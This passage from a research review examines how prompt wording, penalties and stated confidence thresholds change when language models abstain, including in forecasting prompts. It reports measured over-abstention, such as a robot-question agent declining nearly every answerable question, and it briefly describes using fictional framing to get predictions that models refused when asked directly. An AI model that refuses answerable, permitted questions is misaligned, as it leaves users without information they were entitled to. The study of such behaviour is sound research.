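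Zong and colleagues conclude that behaviour is far more sensitive to the abstention reward than to the penalty. Their largest reward, 40 points, supports this because it roughly halved coverage compared with no reward. Multiplying all the points by 10, 100 and 1,000 changed little, which they take to mean that the relative sizes matter. Scaling would have little effect on a model that calculated correctly, but also on one that was largely insensitive to the numbers. The results for the smaller rewards and the 100-point penalty favour insensitivity as the explanation.

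### Pictures, documents and questions without answers

Every PopQA question has an answer, so these results concern only gaps in knowledge. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, tested wording on questions that nobody could answer from the evidence supplied. In their task, called embodied question answering, a model answers questions about video that a robot's camera has recorded in a home. "What is inside the box in the center of the living room?" cannot be answered if the box is shut. When 50 volunteers wrote 500 questions about such videos, 32.4% were unanswerable. The paper's benchmark has 1,636 unanswerable questions and as many answerable ones.

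Wu and colleagues compared an ordinary prompt with two that discussed abstaining. The short one told the model that the question "may require abstention" and asked it to decide whether to respond. The long one described five kinds of unanswerable question and added "Do not guess". The researchers measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, and precision, the share of its abstentions that fell on unanswerable questions.

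For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that accepts images, the short prompt raised recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained) from 28.6% to 75.9% and lowered precision from 76.9% to 56.8%. There are as many answerable questions as unanswerable ones, so the abstention rate on answerable questions is recall × (1 − precision)/precision. It rose from 8.6% to 57.6%. The gap between the two abstention rates was 20 percentage points with the ordinary prompt and 18 with the short one, so the model abstained far more often without getting better at choosing when to abstain. Its score for correct answers fell from 63% to 46%.

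The long prompt produced a gap of 21 points, so explaining the kinds of unanswerable question in detail barely helped. The same prompt worked very badly on an agent that explores a virtual home before it answers. Recall reached 99.5%, but precision was 49.9%, so the agent also abstained on nearly every question it could have answered.

Madhusudhan and colleagues got much better results from a blunter instruction. They took university-level science and engineering questions with pictures, and questions about long documents, and made about half of them unanswerable, for example by masking parts of a picture, hiding the relevant page or rewriting the question to require missing information. They compared an ordinary prompt that didn't mention abstaining with one that warned that mistakes would get the user "imprisoned and fined" and told the model to say "I Don't Know" if unsure. The last two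 columns of the table below are calculated from the paper's overall abstention rates.

| Model and question set | Unanswerable: abstained, ordinary prompt | Unanswerable: abstained, with warning and permission | Answerable: abstained, ordinary prompt | Answerable: abstained, with warning and permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, pictures | 1% | 42% | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-5, pictures | 5% | 37% | 1% | 11% |
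| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, pictures | 4% | 18% | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, documents | 17% | 71% | 2% | 9% |
| GPT-5, documents | 2% | 54% | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, documents | 4% | 38% | 1% | 7% |

Most of the added abstentions were on unanswerable questions. The largest drop in accuracy on answerable questions was 6.5 percentage points, for GPT-5 on pictures, and Qwen's accuracy on documents rose slightly. The paper's figures for Claude and GPT-5 on documents contradict its claim that all the models still answered most of the unanswerable questions.

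Several things could explain the contrast with the robot test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 are much stronger than a 7-billion-parameter model. The instruction tied abstaining to being unsure, whereas in the short robot prompt the model was told only that abstention might be needed, which it could take as a hint about the right answer. Some of the alterations were also easy to notice. With step-by-step reasoning and the warning, Claude abstained on 86% of document questions when the researchers had removed evidence, but on only 38% when they had added contradictory text. It abstained on 26% of questions with partly masked or cropped pictures.

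The experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the permission, because it has no condition with only one of them. In I-CALM, GPT-5 mini already had permission to abstain, and raising the announced penalty to 100 points didn't make it more cautious. Permission may therefore account for much of the effect in Madhusudhan and colleagues' experiment too, though theirs used a threat of prison and a picture task, whereas I-CALM used a points table and trivia questions.

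In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues tested a carefully written system prompt on a broader collection of questions, including ones with false premises, missing details and unknown answers. The prompt increased abstention, but they concluded that it didn't fix the models' basic inability to reason about uncertainty. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and additional reasoning training made models worse at it.

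### Released doubt or general reluctance

Madhusudhan and colleagues interpret the sharp rise in abstention as evidence that the models already had signs of uncertainty, which the ordinary prompt suppressed. The alternative explanation is that cautious wording makes a model less willing to answer any question, and some of the answers it withholds happen to be wrong.

The models' confidence ratings support the idea that permission releases doubt they already had. In one condition the models rated their confidence from 1 to 5, with no mention of abstaining, and the researchers counted any answer rated 3 or lower as an abstention. By this rule, GPT-5 abstained on 59% of the unanswerable questions on documents, compared with 2% when it was given neither permission to abstain nor a request for a rating, and 54% with the warning and permission. GPT-5 could evidently signal doubt about most of these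 questions without being invited to abstain. The ratings were less informative for the other models, identifying 53% of the unanswerable questions on documents for Claude and 14% for Qwen, well below the results with the warning and permission. The cut-off of 3 also makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers chose it using the same questions.

General reluctance fits the robot test better, because abstention there rose by about the same amount on answerable and unanswerable questions. It also fits Llama's abstaining on nearly every PopQA question. Another example is a variant in which Madhusudhan and colleagues had a second copy of the model check each answer and told it that "incorrect approval is worse than abstaining". When Claude was tested on documents, this system abstained on 85% of the unanswerable questions but also on 42% of the answerable ones, and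 accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 67% to 46%.

The two explanations could both be true if a model can roughly rank its answers by how doubtful they are, and cautious wording only raises the confidence required to answer. The model would then be more reluctant to give any answer, but it would withhold the most doubtful ones first. Its abstentions would look well targeted if the ranking is good and almost random if it is poor. The same sentence could therefore be useful for Claude and useless for a small model, even though it works the same way in both.

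If the wording changed only how confident a model must be before it answers, it would do no better than ranking answers by stated confidence at the same coverage. GPT-5 mini roughly fit this pattern, with I-CALM doing slightly worse than ranking. I-CALM did better than ranking for Llama and Gemini, so the full prompt may have led them to use information not reflected in their plain confidence figures. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods use different prompts and hence produce different guesses.

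Results across question sets are also evidence against the idea that the wording simply lets models express doubt they already have. On TriviaQA, the easiest of the three sets in the I-CALM paper, five models answered between 83.5% and 98.1% of questions under the full prompt. All five answered far fewer on PopQA, as expected if models abstain when they don't know. But SimpleQA-Verified is much harder than PopQA, and GPT-5 mini answered more of it under the full prompt, 74% compared with 56%, and got 87% of those answers wrong. When the prompt only gave it permission to abstain, it answered just 16% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions and got 82% of those answers wrong.

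## Telling the model how sure it must be

A prompt can state how sure a model must be to answer, rather than letting it choose its own threshold or work one out from a table of points. A model that is 65% sure should answer if the stated threshold is 50% and abstain if it is 75%. A model that follows the threshold will abstain more as the threshold rises. But a model can also abstain more without following it, because any mention of abstaining may make it more cautious.

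### The proposal and its first trial

Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a few extra tests for hallucination can't outweigh the many that reward guessing. In the 2026 version of their work, each question comes with the rule "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%", or another percentage, and abstaining earns that percentage of the marks for a correct answer.

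They tried this on four of the leading companies' most capable models, using all the SimpleQA questions. All four abstained more as the threshold rose. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, quotes the models' scores on the penalty scale. The table converts them to the prompt's units, in which a correct answer earns 1 point.

| Model | Score at a threshold of 0.75 | Score at a threshold of 0.9 |
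|---|---|---|
| Always abstaining | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Every model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The score is Ca + (1 − C)t, where C is coverage, a is the share of given answers that are right, and t is the threshold, which is also the credit for abstaining. The score is below t exactly when a is below t, so at a threshold of 0.9, fewer than 90% of each model's answers were right. Gemini 3 Pro must have got at least one question in six wrong to receive its score at that threshold.

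The models may have given too little weight to the threshold, or they may have applied it correctly to inflated estimates of their chances of being right. The scores don't show which explanation is right. The rise in abstention doesn't either, because a prompt that mentions 90% may simply sound stricter than one that mentions 50%.

### Naming the reply and raising the threshold

Moon's study separates the effect of the threshold from the effect of offering a way to abstain. It used OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B, small open models whose makers publish the successive stages of training. Moon tested three checkpoints, or saved versions, of each model: one after training on example replies, one after training on preferences between replies, and the released model. The 12 checkpoints are far from independent because they come from only four training recipes, two of them nearly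 identical.

Each checkpoint answered 500 trivia questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA. Moon varied the threshold and whether the prompt included the extra line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." A larger language model graded each reply as correct, wrong or an abstention. Its grades matched hand-checked labels for 97% of a random sample of 240 replies.

The table shows abstention rates for the released models and the average over all 12 checkpoints.

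| Model | No rule | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | Line, no rule | Line, 0.5 | Line, 0.75 | Line, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 80% | 70% | 68% | 58% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2% | 8% | 4% | 3% | 23% | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 81% | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 5% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 48% | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| Average of 12 | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

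At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. When the prompt gave no threshold, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%. The rule requires abstention to rise with the threshold, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

With the line, abstention already averaged 93% at the lowest threshold, so the flat result is weak evidence by itself. But abstention also didn't rise without the line, where it had plenty of room to. Moon also tested eight other open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With the line, four of them abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 added at most 3.4 percentage points.

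The checkpoints could also have been following the rule but with very low confidence in their answers. The released OLMo 3 abstained at every threshold on 483 of the 500 questions, which is correct behaviour if it estimated less than a 50% chance of being right on each. When Moon told it never to abstain, it answered 32% of those questions correctly. That is low enough to make heavy abstention reasonable, but a model better able to judge its own answers would have answered some of the questions.

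The measured abstention rate also depends on how researchers count abstentions. Without the line, more than a third of the replies the grader counted as abstentions didn't state this in their first sentence. At 0.75, a simple program that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" found an average abstention rate of 14%, while the grader found 20%.

### Decisions that reverse

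If a model follows the rule and its belief about an answer stays fixed, raising the threshold can make it stop answering but can't make it start. Suppose a model abstains on the Canberra question at 0.5 but answers at 0.9. Abstaining at 0.5 is right only if its probability of being correct is below 0.5, and answering at 0.9 is right only if that probability is above 0.9. The probability can't be both, so either the model isn't following the rule or its belief changed between the two prompts.

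Moon looked for such reversals by asking 1,000 questions at five thresholds between 0.5 and 0.99, without the "I abstain" line. On average, 13.5% of a checkpoint's questions had a reversal, ranging from 1.4% for an early version of OLMo 2 to 40.1% for the released OLMo 3. The early OLMo 2 answered almost everything at every threshold, so it had few abstentions to reverse. A low rate doesn't by itself show that a model responds well to the threshold, because a model that always or never abstains has no reversals.

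A reversal can occur even when the model takes the threshold into account. A demand for 90% certainty might change how the model works through the question and make it more confident in its answer. A small change in the prompt can also change a close decision. Random sampling didn't cause the reversals, because Moon set the models to produce their most probable text each time.

With the "I abstain" line, an average of only 2% of questions had reversals. This figure overstates the line's benefit because it covers three thresholds instead of five, and because the models gave few answers that could be part of a reversal.

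### The same threshold in other words

Moon compared several ways of stating the rule at a threshold of 0.75. All but one of the prompts in this table give the model the same figure, so a model that followed that figure would abstain at about the same rate under each of those prompts.

| Added to the question | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Original rule, after a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
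| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Original rule | 20% |
| Answer only if more than 75% confident; 1 point if right, −3 if wrong, 0 for "I don't know" | 24% |
| Below 75%, reply "I don't know"; 1 point if right, 0 if wrong, 0.75 for "I don't know" | 35% |
| If you don't know, say "I don't know" (no threshold) | 55% |
| Original rule, with the "I abstain" line | 91% |

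Telling the model it could abstain, without stating a confidence threshold, produced more abstention than five of the six prompts that stated one. The difference between 10% and 35% is a particular problem for benchmarks that use stated thresholds, because both prompts are reasonable paraphrases of the same instruction.

The "I abstain" line both names a reply and rules out anything longer than an answer, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. The limit on length probably isn't what raised abstention, since asking for a few words lowered it. But naming a reply isn't enough by itself, since the version with a 3-point penalty names "I don't know" and reached only 24% abstention. The line may work because it presents abstaining as one of only two permitted replies, much as a listed "Unknown" option does.

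### When the prompt supplies the probability

A model might fail to follow a threshold because it can't estimate its chance of being right. Moon tested this by supplying the estimate. The prompt showed the model a question and its own earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct (70%, for example), gave the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The stated probabilities ranged from 20% to 95%, and Moon tested 50 questions with every combination.

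If a model is 70% sure of its answer, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should change its decision from answering to abstaining, but if it is 20% or 95% sure, the decision should stay the same. Moon's measure is the average drop in the probability of answering where the decision should change, minus the average drop where it shouldn't. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. A model with its thresholds in the right places still scores lower if it switches gradually from answering to abstaining. Moon calculates a score of 0.89 for a steep switch and 0.05 for a very gradual one.

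The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037, and the released OLMo 3 did best, with 0.093. Its actual switching point, the stated probability at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain, moved from 55% to 68% as the threshold rose from 50% to 90%. The released Tulu 3's switching point fell from 11% to 5%.

Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 relied about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the probability in the prompt, so the test didn't fully remove self-assessment for them. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the supplied probability and still adjusted far too little.

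The models did better when Moon removed the question and answer and described only "a candidate answer" with a given probability. The average rose to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints reached 0.30 to 0.51. The models could apparently compare two percentages to some extent, but barely did so when the prompt included a real answer of their own.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

The experimenter, rather than the model, can compare the model's confidence with the threshold. Moon first forbade the model to abstain, so that it answered every question. In a fresh conversation, the model then judged whether each answer was true or false, and Moon recorded the probability it assigned to "true", known as P(True). Moon used questions with known answers to adjust these probabilities to match how often the answers were correct, and kept only answers whose adjusted probability exceeded the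 threshold. Under this procedure, raising the threshold can't increase coverage, whatever the model does.

The next table compares the external threshold with the "I abstain" line on the same 500 questions. The scores are points per question above what always abstaining would earn, on a scale where a correct answer earns 1.

| Threshold | Answered: line | Answered: external | Right among answers: line | Right among answers: external | Score: line | Score: external | Score: perfect selection |
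|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | +0.025 | +0.092 | +0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | +0.008 | +0.012 | +0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | +0.001 | +0.047 |

When the prompt includes the line stating the threshold, accuracy stays at about 80% whatever the threshold, so the model is too cautious at 0.5 and not cautious enough at 0.9. The external threshold clearly did better than the line at 0.5. Its advantage at 0.75 could be chance, and neither method gained much at 0.9.

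The improvement at 0.5 came mainly from answering more questions. When Moon used P(True) to select the same number of questions as the models had answered with the line, the selected answers weren't clearly more accurate. By a rough calculation from the averages, J at this threshold is about 0.11 with the line and 0.44 with the external threshold. But a model that answers only 7% of questions couldn't reach a J above about 0.16 here even if all its answers were right.

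The conversion to realistic probabilities also has to suit the questions. When Moon fitted it to TriviaQA and applied it to the more obscure PopQA, with the external threshold at 0.75, the model answered 29% of questions and scored below always abstaining. Unconverted P(True) also did worse than always abstaining, scoring 0.65 per question against 0.75. The method therefore needs labelled questions similar to the real ones, as well as a second run of the model for each answer.

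### Training a model to follow the figure

Moon also trained the released OLMo 3 on examples that showed it when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5, 4% at 0.6 and 1% at 0.75, a drop in the right direction, but it answered only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered the most. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt at 0.75 raised the share of questions it answered from 1% to over 90%, so the caution it had learned depended on the exact form of the prompt.

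Training on four thresholds gave more orderly results. The model answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, with reversals on just 0.1% of questions. At 0.75, it still did no better than always abstaining, and asking for a short reply made it answer 93% of questions. Moon trained this version only once and gave it more examples, so the improvement may not come from the additional thresholds. Moon also cites Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), who found that separate models, each trained for one penalty, could beat an external threshold when penalties were high.

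### Penalties in place of a stated threshold

Other experiments tell the model how answers are scored and leave it to work out how sure it must be to answer. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025; not the group that tested robots) gave four-option multiple-choice questions to six commercial models released in 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models could abstain by refusing, which scored 0 points. When a right answer scored +1 and a wrong one −8, answering had a higher expected score than refusing only if the chance of being right was above 8/9, or about 89%. When the scores were +8 and −1, the threshold fell to 1/9, or about 11%, so even a random guess, with a 25% chance of being right, was worth making.

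In the most extreme version, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could not raise the score. The models still abstained on only 6% to 42% of questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. When the researchers posed the same gamble without a question, for example as a choice among boxes, the models declined it 93% to 99% of the time.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models can weigh the odds but fail to do so while also answering a question and judging their own confidence. They split the work into three requests, one for the answer, one for the confidence and one for the decision, and passed each result to the next. With the 8-point penalty, this raised the average score per question from −3.47 to −1.31 on GPQA and from −0.57 to −0.16 on medical exam questions. Both are still below zero, the score for always abstaining. On MMLU, a general-knowledge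 test, the average reached +0.01. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt did not consistently help.

Moon's test with a supplied probability complicates this explanation. The model did not have to answer the question or estimate its confidence, and its decisions still hardly followed the threshold when its own answer was visible. But Moon's checkpoints were much smaller than GPT-4o, so the two groups of models may have failed for different reasons.

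*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more recent models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. A correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost up to 100 points. At the 100-point penalty, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 99% sure. As the penalty grew, the models' abstention rates and reported confidence barely changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts, GPT-5-mini's reported confidence averaged 67% at penalties of 10 points or more, where it needed to be at least 91% sure to justify answering. Its decisions to answer or abstain matched its reported confidence only 26% of the time.

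Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, using those confidence figures. All ten models scored better on the exam at the high penalties, but still lower than if they had always abstained. The researchers describe the models as aware of their uncertainty but unable to act on it. That description is hard to reconcile with expected calibration errors of 0.47 to 0.85 on this exam, which mean that the models were grossly overconfident. Much of the gain probably came from abstaining on most questions, because few confidence figures clear a threshold of 91% or more. The description fits the GPQA results better, where GPT-5-mini's calibration error was only 0.09 and applying the threshold externally raised its score modestly.

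The wording of the prompt may also have kept abstention low. It offered the models the choice to abstain, then immediately told them to "Provide your best answer in your own words" and to state their confidence. In the I-CALM experiments, asking for a confidence figure greatly increased coverage. Wang and colleagues tried a second prompt that told the models to abstain if they weren't confident enough. It had a negligible effect, but it still asked for a best answer.

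Moon cites another experiment on penalties, by Kim and Jung (2026), which used multiple-choice questions with no valid option. An instruction to abstain affected abstention more than the size of the penalty did. That fits the other results, but such questions are a limited test of whether a model follows a threshold, because a model that identifies every option as wrong should abstain whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 100. The size of the penalty matters only if the model assigns some probability to one of the options being right.

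### Whether larger models follow thresholds better

Larger models seem to respond more to the confidence threshold. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose. Moon gave the four released small models the same prompts with 200 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, and none abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from models between these extremes and above them. With no threshold in the prompt, Google's Gemma 27B tended to abstain when its confidence fell below about 39%, so it had its own working threshold. When the prompt stated a threshold, abstention rose with that threshold and also depended on the model's confidence. But abstention sometimes matched the stated threshold poorly. Moon reports from the same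 study that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, where it should abstain only if its confidence is below 10%.

Moon's additional open models show the same pattern in the test with supplied probabilities. The score rose from 0.01 for OLMo 2 7B to 0.25 for the 32B version, and from 0.15 for Qwen3-8B to 0.46 for Qwen3-14B. But when Qwen3-14B had to judge its own answers, with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention by only 3.4 points. It could compare a given probability with a threshold but did not apply that skill to its own answers.

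Using larger models and additional reasoning hasn't removed the problem in the experiments with penalties. Wu and colleagues tested o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length, on GPQA with the 8-point penalty. The models scored −1.74 and −1.41 when they had to do everything in one reply, and −0.52 and −0.23 when the researchers split the work into separate requests. Wang and colleagues found that penalties had little effect on GPT-5-mini or the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2.

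The frontier models may have responded because Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold outright, while Wang and colleagues gave only the points. The frontier models may also have been more capable. Nobody has compared the two kinds of prompt on the same models across the full range of sizes. The frontier models in the case study date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

A larger model can also score well without following the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, OLMo 2 32B earned 0.83 points per question, well above the score for never answering, because about 88% of the answers it gave were right. But it abstained on 40% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 and 37% at 0.9. At the 0.75 threshold, adding the "I abstain" line raised its abstention rate to 98% and cut its score to 0.75, almost exactly the score for never answering.

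## Refusals and "unknowable" answers in forecasting prompts

Somebody knows Adam Kalai's birthday even if a model does not, but nobody yet knows who will win next month's election. A model could truthfully answer any question about the winner with "I don't know", but that would leave out useful information, because polls and past results usually show that one candidate is more likely to win. If a candidate leads by ten points a week before the vote, a forecast of 90% helps the reader far more than an abstention.

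"Nobody can know" conveys the same information as "50%" for a fair coin flip, but for the election it is true only in the sense that the result isn't certain, and it leaves out the evidence from polls.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from missing knowledge, so a perfect system would solve every mathematics problem with complete confidence. The other comes from randomness in the event itself, which even a perfect forecaster would have to express. The probability is itself the answer to a forecasting question, whereas in a trivia test it indicates how confident the model is in its answer.

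### Prompts that demand a number

Many forecasting prompts forbid abstention because a model can nearly always give a probability. Dai and colleagues took yes/no questions from Metaculus, a site where people submit probability forecasts, and Polymarket, where they bet on outcomes. Their prompt required a number between 0 and 1 "UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES" and added, "If for some reason you can't answer, pick the base rate". The base rate is how often similar events happen. Forecasting researchers have used almost the same wording since 2024. Some longer prompts tell the model to start every question with a base rate, drawn from a group of comparable past events, and then adjust it for the particular case.

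The phrase "for some reason" covers very different situations. Suppose you ask a model whether a small country's parliament will pass its budget by March, whether a named politician will die this year, and whether a fair coin will land heads. If the prompt allowed it, the model might reply "I don't know" to the first, refuse the second as a matter of policy, and call the third unpredictable. With the fallback, it might reply 0.9, 0.02 and 0.5. All three are sensible forecasts, but a reader can no longer tell which question the model lacked information about, which it would have refused, and which nobody could answer.

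If nine in ten such budgets pass on time, 0.9 is a good forecast for someone who knows nothing else. But another model might reach the same figure after weighing the size of the government's majority and a threatened rebellion. A reader who sees only the two numbers would attribute the same belief to both models. Coverage is also 100% because the prompt requires an answer, so it doesn't show that the model was willing to give one.

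A good score doesn't rule out heavy use of the fallback either. In Dai and colleagues' test set, 83% of the questions resolved to "No", so forecasting 17% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.17 × 0.83, or about 0.141. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse, at 0.146, and the six other general-purpose models scored between 0.157 and 0.185. The comparison is unfair to the models, which weren't told the 17% figure. They were also better than a constant forecast at telling events that happened from events that didn't. When only one of two events happened, Claude had given that one the higher probability about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So it wasn't repeating a single base rate, though it could have used different base rates for different kinds of event. The paper doesn't report how often any model used the fallback.

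Dai and colleagues used a separate prompt to ask the model how confident it was in its own probability, and the stated confidence had little relation to the size of the forecasting error. The spread among repeated forecasts from the same model was more informative, although it became less so where uncertainty was high.

Their main proposal is a calibrator, a small language model that reads the question and another model's forecast. It produces a Beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible value of the event's probability is. The distribution has two parameters, α and β. Its mean, α/(α + β), is the revised forecast, and its variance is

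αβ / [(α + β)²(α + β + 1)].

With α = 30 and β = 20, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 0.07. With α = 3 and β = 2, the mean is still 0.6 but the standard deviation is 0.20, so the forecast is much less settled. Yes/no outcomes alone can't readily teach the calibrator this difference, because each event happens only once and its chance of happening is 0.6 in both cases. The researchers therefore also trained it on the spread of human forecasts. (Their final version blends five Beta distributions.)

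The calibrator's variance predicted forecasting errors better than stated confidence did. However, it can't be used to identify a number that replaced a refusal, because the calibrator's only inputs are the question and the number. To find out how often the fallback stands in for a refusal, an evaluator would have to ask the same questions again with a prompt that allows one.

Researchers have also used fiction to get predictions from models that refuse direct requests. Pham and Cunningham (2024) asked ChatGPT for stories set after the events they wanted it to predict. The stories contained predictions that direct requests often failed to produce, and GPT-4's were more accurate on some subjects, including the main Academy Awards. Those models are now old, and Lu (2025) found that fictional framing made forecasts on Metaculus questions less accurate than direct requests did. A prediction in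 a story is also hard to interpret, since it may be there to suit the plot.

### A forecasting prompt with a way out

In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked models forecasting questions and let them decline to answer. The main experiment had 40 cases, and the question in each was whether an asset's price would be higher ten trading days later. The price rose in half of the cases. All the cases were dated after the models' training data ended.

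The prompt gave the date and told the model it was an analyst's assistant helping a client. The model could give its "best directional probabilistic call", use a web search that returned nothing about the future, or decline. Declining meant telling the client that this was "a genuinely unpredictable future outcome" which no tool or analysis could reliably resolve. A model that answered also gave a probability from 0 to 100. Aggarwal calls the choice to answer "commitment", whatever probability the model gave.

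Twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, saw each question with different amounts of market data.

| Data shown with the question | Commitment |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| Full panel of technical indicators | 54.0% |
| Full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

This experiment used real data, although the paper's subtitle and abstract make it easy to read the rise from 6.5% to 54.0% as an effect of fabricated evidence. A separate experiment with 24 market events tested invented figures. Commitment was 24.5% with a small panel and 37.6% with a fuller one. It was 38.3% when Aggarwal replaced six indicators in the fuller panel with values from an earlier date, and 36.8% when everything on the panel except the asset's name was false. The false figures were plausible and consistent with one another, so the models had no way to detect them.

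The paper sometimes describes the 24.5% as the rate with "no panel at all", but its method description lists a price, a seven-day change and two indicators in that condition, so the comparison is between a short display and a long one. The long display raised commitment by about the same amount whether its contents were true or false, which supports Aggarwal's conclusion that the models were responding to its appearance. In another test, with seven models and 16 cryptocurrency events, commitment rose from 0% with no indicators to 5% with two, 32% with four and 50% with seven.

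News articles are a different kind of context because they can contain facts relevant to the outcome, but adding them to forecasting prompts often failed to improve the accuracy of models from 2024.

### When the prompt names the safe answer

Aggarwal left lines such as "50 = coin flip" and an explicit "UNKNOWABLE" option out of the prompt because, in pilot runs, either wording had suppressed the effect by supplying the safe answer. The paper gives no figures for the pilots, so we don't know how large the suppression was, which models showed it, or whether it differed between the two wordings.

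This makes overconfidence harder to measure. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a financial assistant predicts share prices when clients ask it to. The test prompt explains that 50 means a coin flip, and the assistant replies "50" to nine questions in ten. The evaluator concludes that the assistant rarely makes unfounded predictions. But clients don't usually add that explanation, and without it the assistant might predict a rise or fall for most of the same questions. The test can't show whether the low rate reflects good judgement or the hint in the prompt.

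The final prompt also contains a hint, because its option to decline calls the outcome "genuinely unpredictable", which is close to what "UNKNOWABLE" means. Models may have chosen the longer wording less often because it makes such a strong claim. A model that assigned the indicators even slight predictive value couldn't truthfully tell the client that no analysis would help. The prompt had no weaker option, such as "I'm not sure".

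The clearest figures on wording come from a remedy that Aggarwal tested. Aggarwal added a paragraph with instructions to classify the question as knowable or unknowable before acting, and compared it with a paragraph of similar length with instructions to be thorough and diligent.

| Change to the prompt | Commitment with the full panel |
|---|---|
| None | 54.0% |
| "Be thorough and diligent" | 47.6% |
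| Classify the question's knowability first | 10.2% |
| Mention a coin flip or add "UNKNOWABLE" (pilot runs) | Lower, but no figure given |

Asking about knowability lowered commitment by almost 44 percentage points, so prompt length can explain only a small part of the fall. With the full panel, the models classified 90% of the questions as irreducibly uncertain and then forecast fewer than 1% of those. Aggarwal concludes that the models can judge whether a question is knowable but don't normally use that judgement when deciding whether to answer.

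The paragraph may also have worked as a hint, since asking whether a question is knowable suggests that it might not be. If the models had become reluctant to answer in general, they should also have declined questions that could be answered from the panel, and Aggarwal found no measurable loss on those. But those questions only require the model to read or compare figures, such as checking whether an indicator called the 14-day RSI is above 42.6. A model could easily distinguish them from questions that require a forecast, and follow the hint only on the latter. In the cryptocurrency, sports and weather sets that Aggarwal added later, every unknowable question contained the word "will" and no answerable question did.

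The prompt with the higher rate may not be the more realistic one. Aggarwal chose the wording that produced the 54.0% rate partly because other wordings had hidden the effect. A company might tell its financial assistant that short-term prices are close to coin flips, and its customers would see behaviour closer to the lower rate.

A fuller experiment would vary the wording and the data independently, asking each model the question with and without the coin-flip line and with and without the panel. It would also include questions about the future that have definite answers, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour. If the coin-flip line lowered commitment only on market questions, it would be helping models recognise unpredictability, but if it also lowered commitment on the alarm questions, it would only be making them more cautious in general.

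### Forecasts close to 50%

Even a reply of 50% counts as commitment under this definition. Aggarwal also tried a stricter one, which required a probability at least 15 points away from 50, and commitment with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 7.5%. About 86% of the forecasts were therefore between 35% and 65%.

Many of these replies were closer to "it could go either way" than to a confident prediction. A client who hears "52%" learns about as much as one who hears that nobody can know. Aggarwal counts only declining as correct, but under the definitions used here, 50% is a complete answer to an unknowable question. On this second view, the 54.0% mostly reflects a change in how models expressed their uncertainty.

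Excluding replies of exactly 50%, however, only about 36% of the forecasts favoured the outcome that occurred. The Brier score was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 for always replying 50%. If both outcomes had been equally likely, a forecast eight points from 50% would have had an expected score of 0.25 + 0.08², or about 0.256. Most of the excess over 0.25 therefore came from favouring the wrong outcome.

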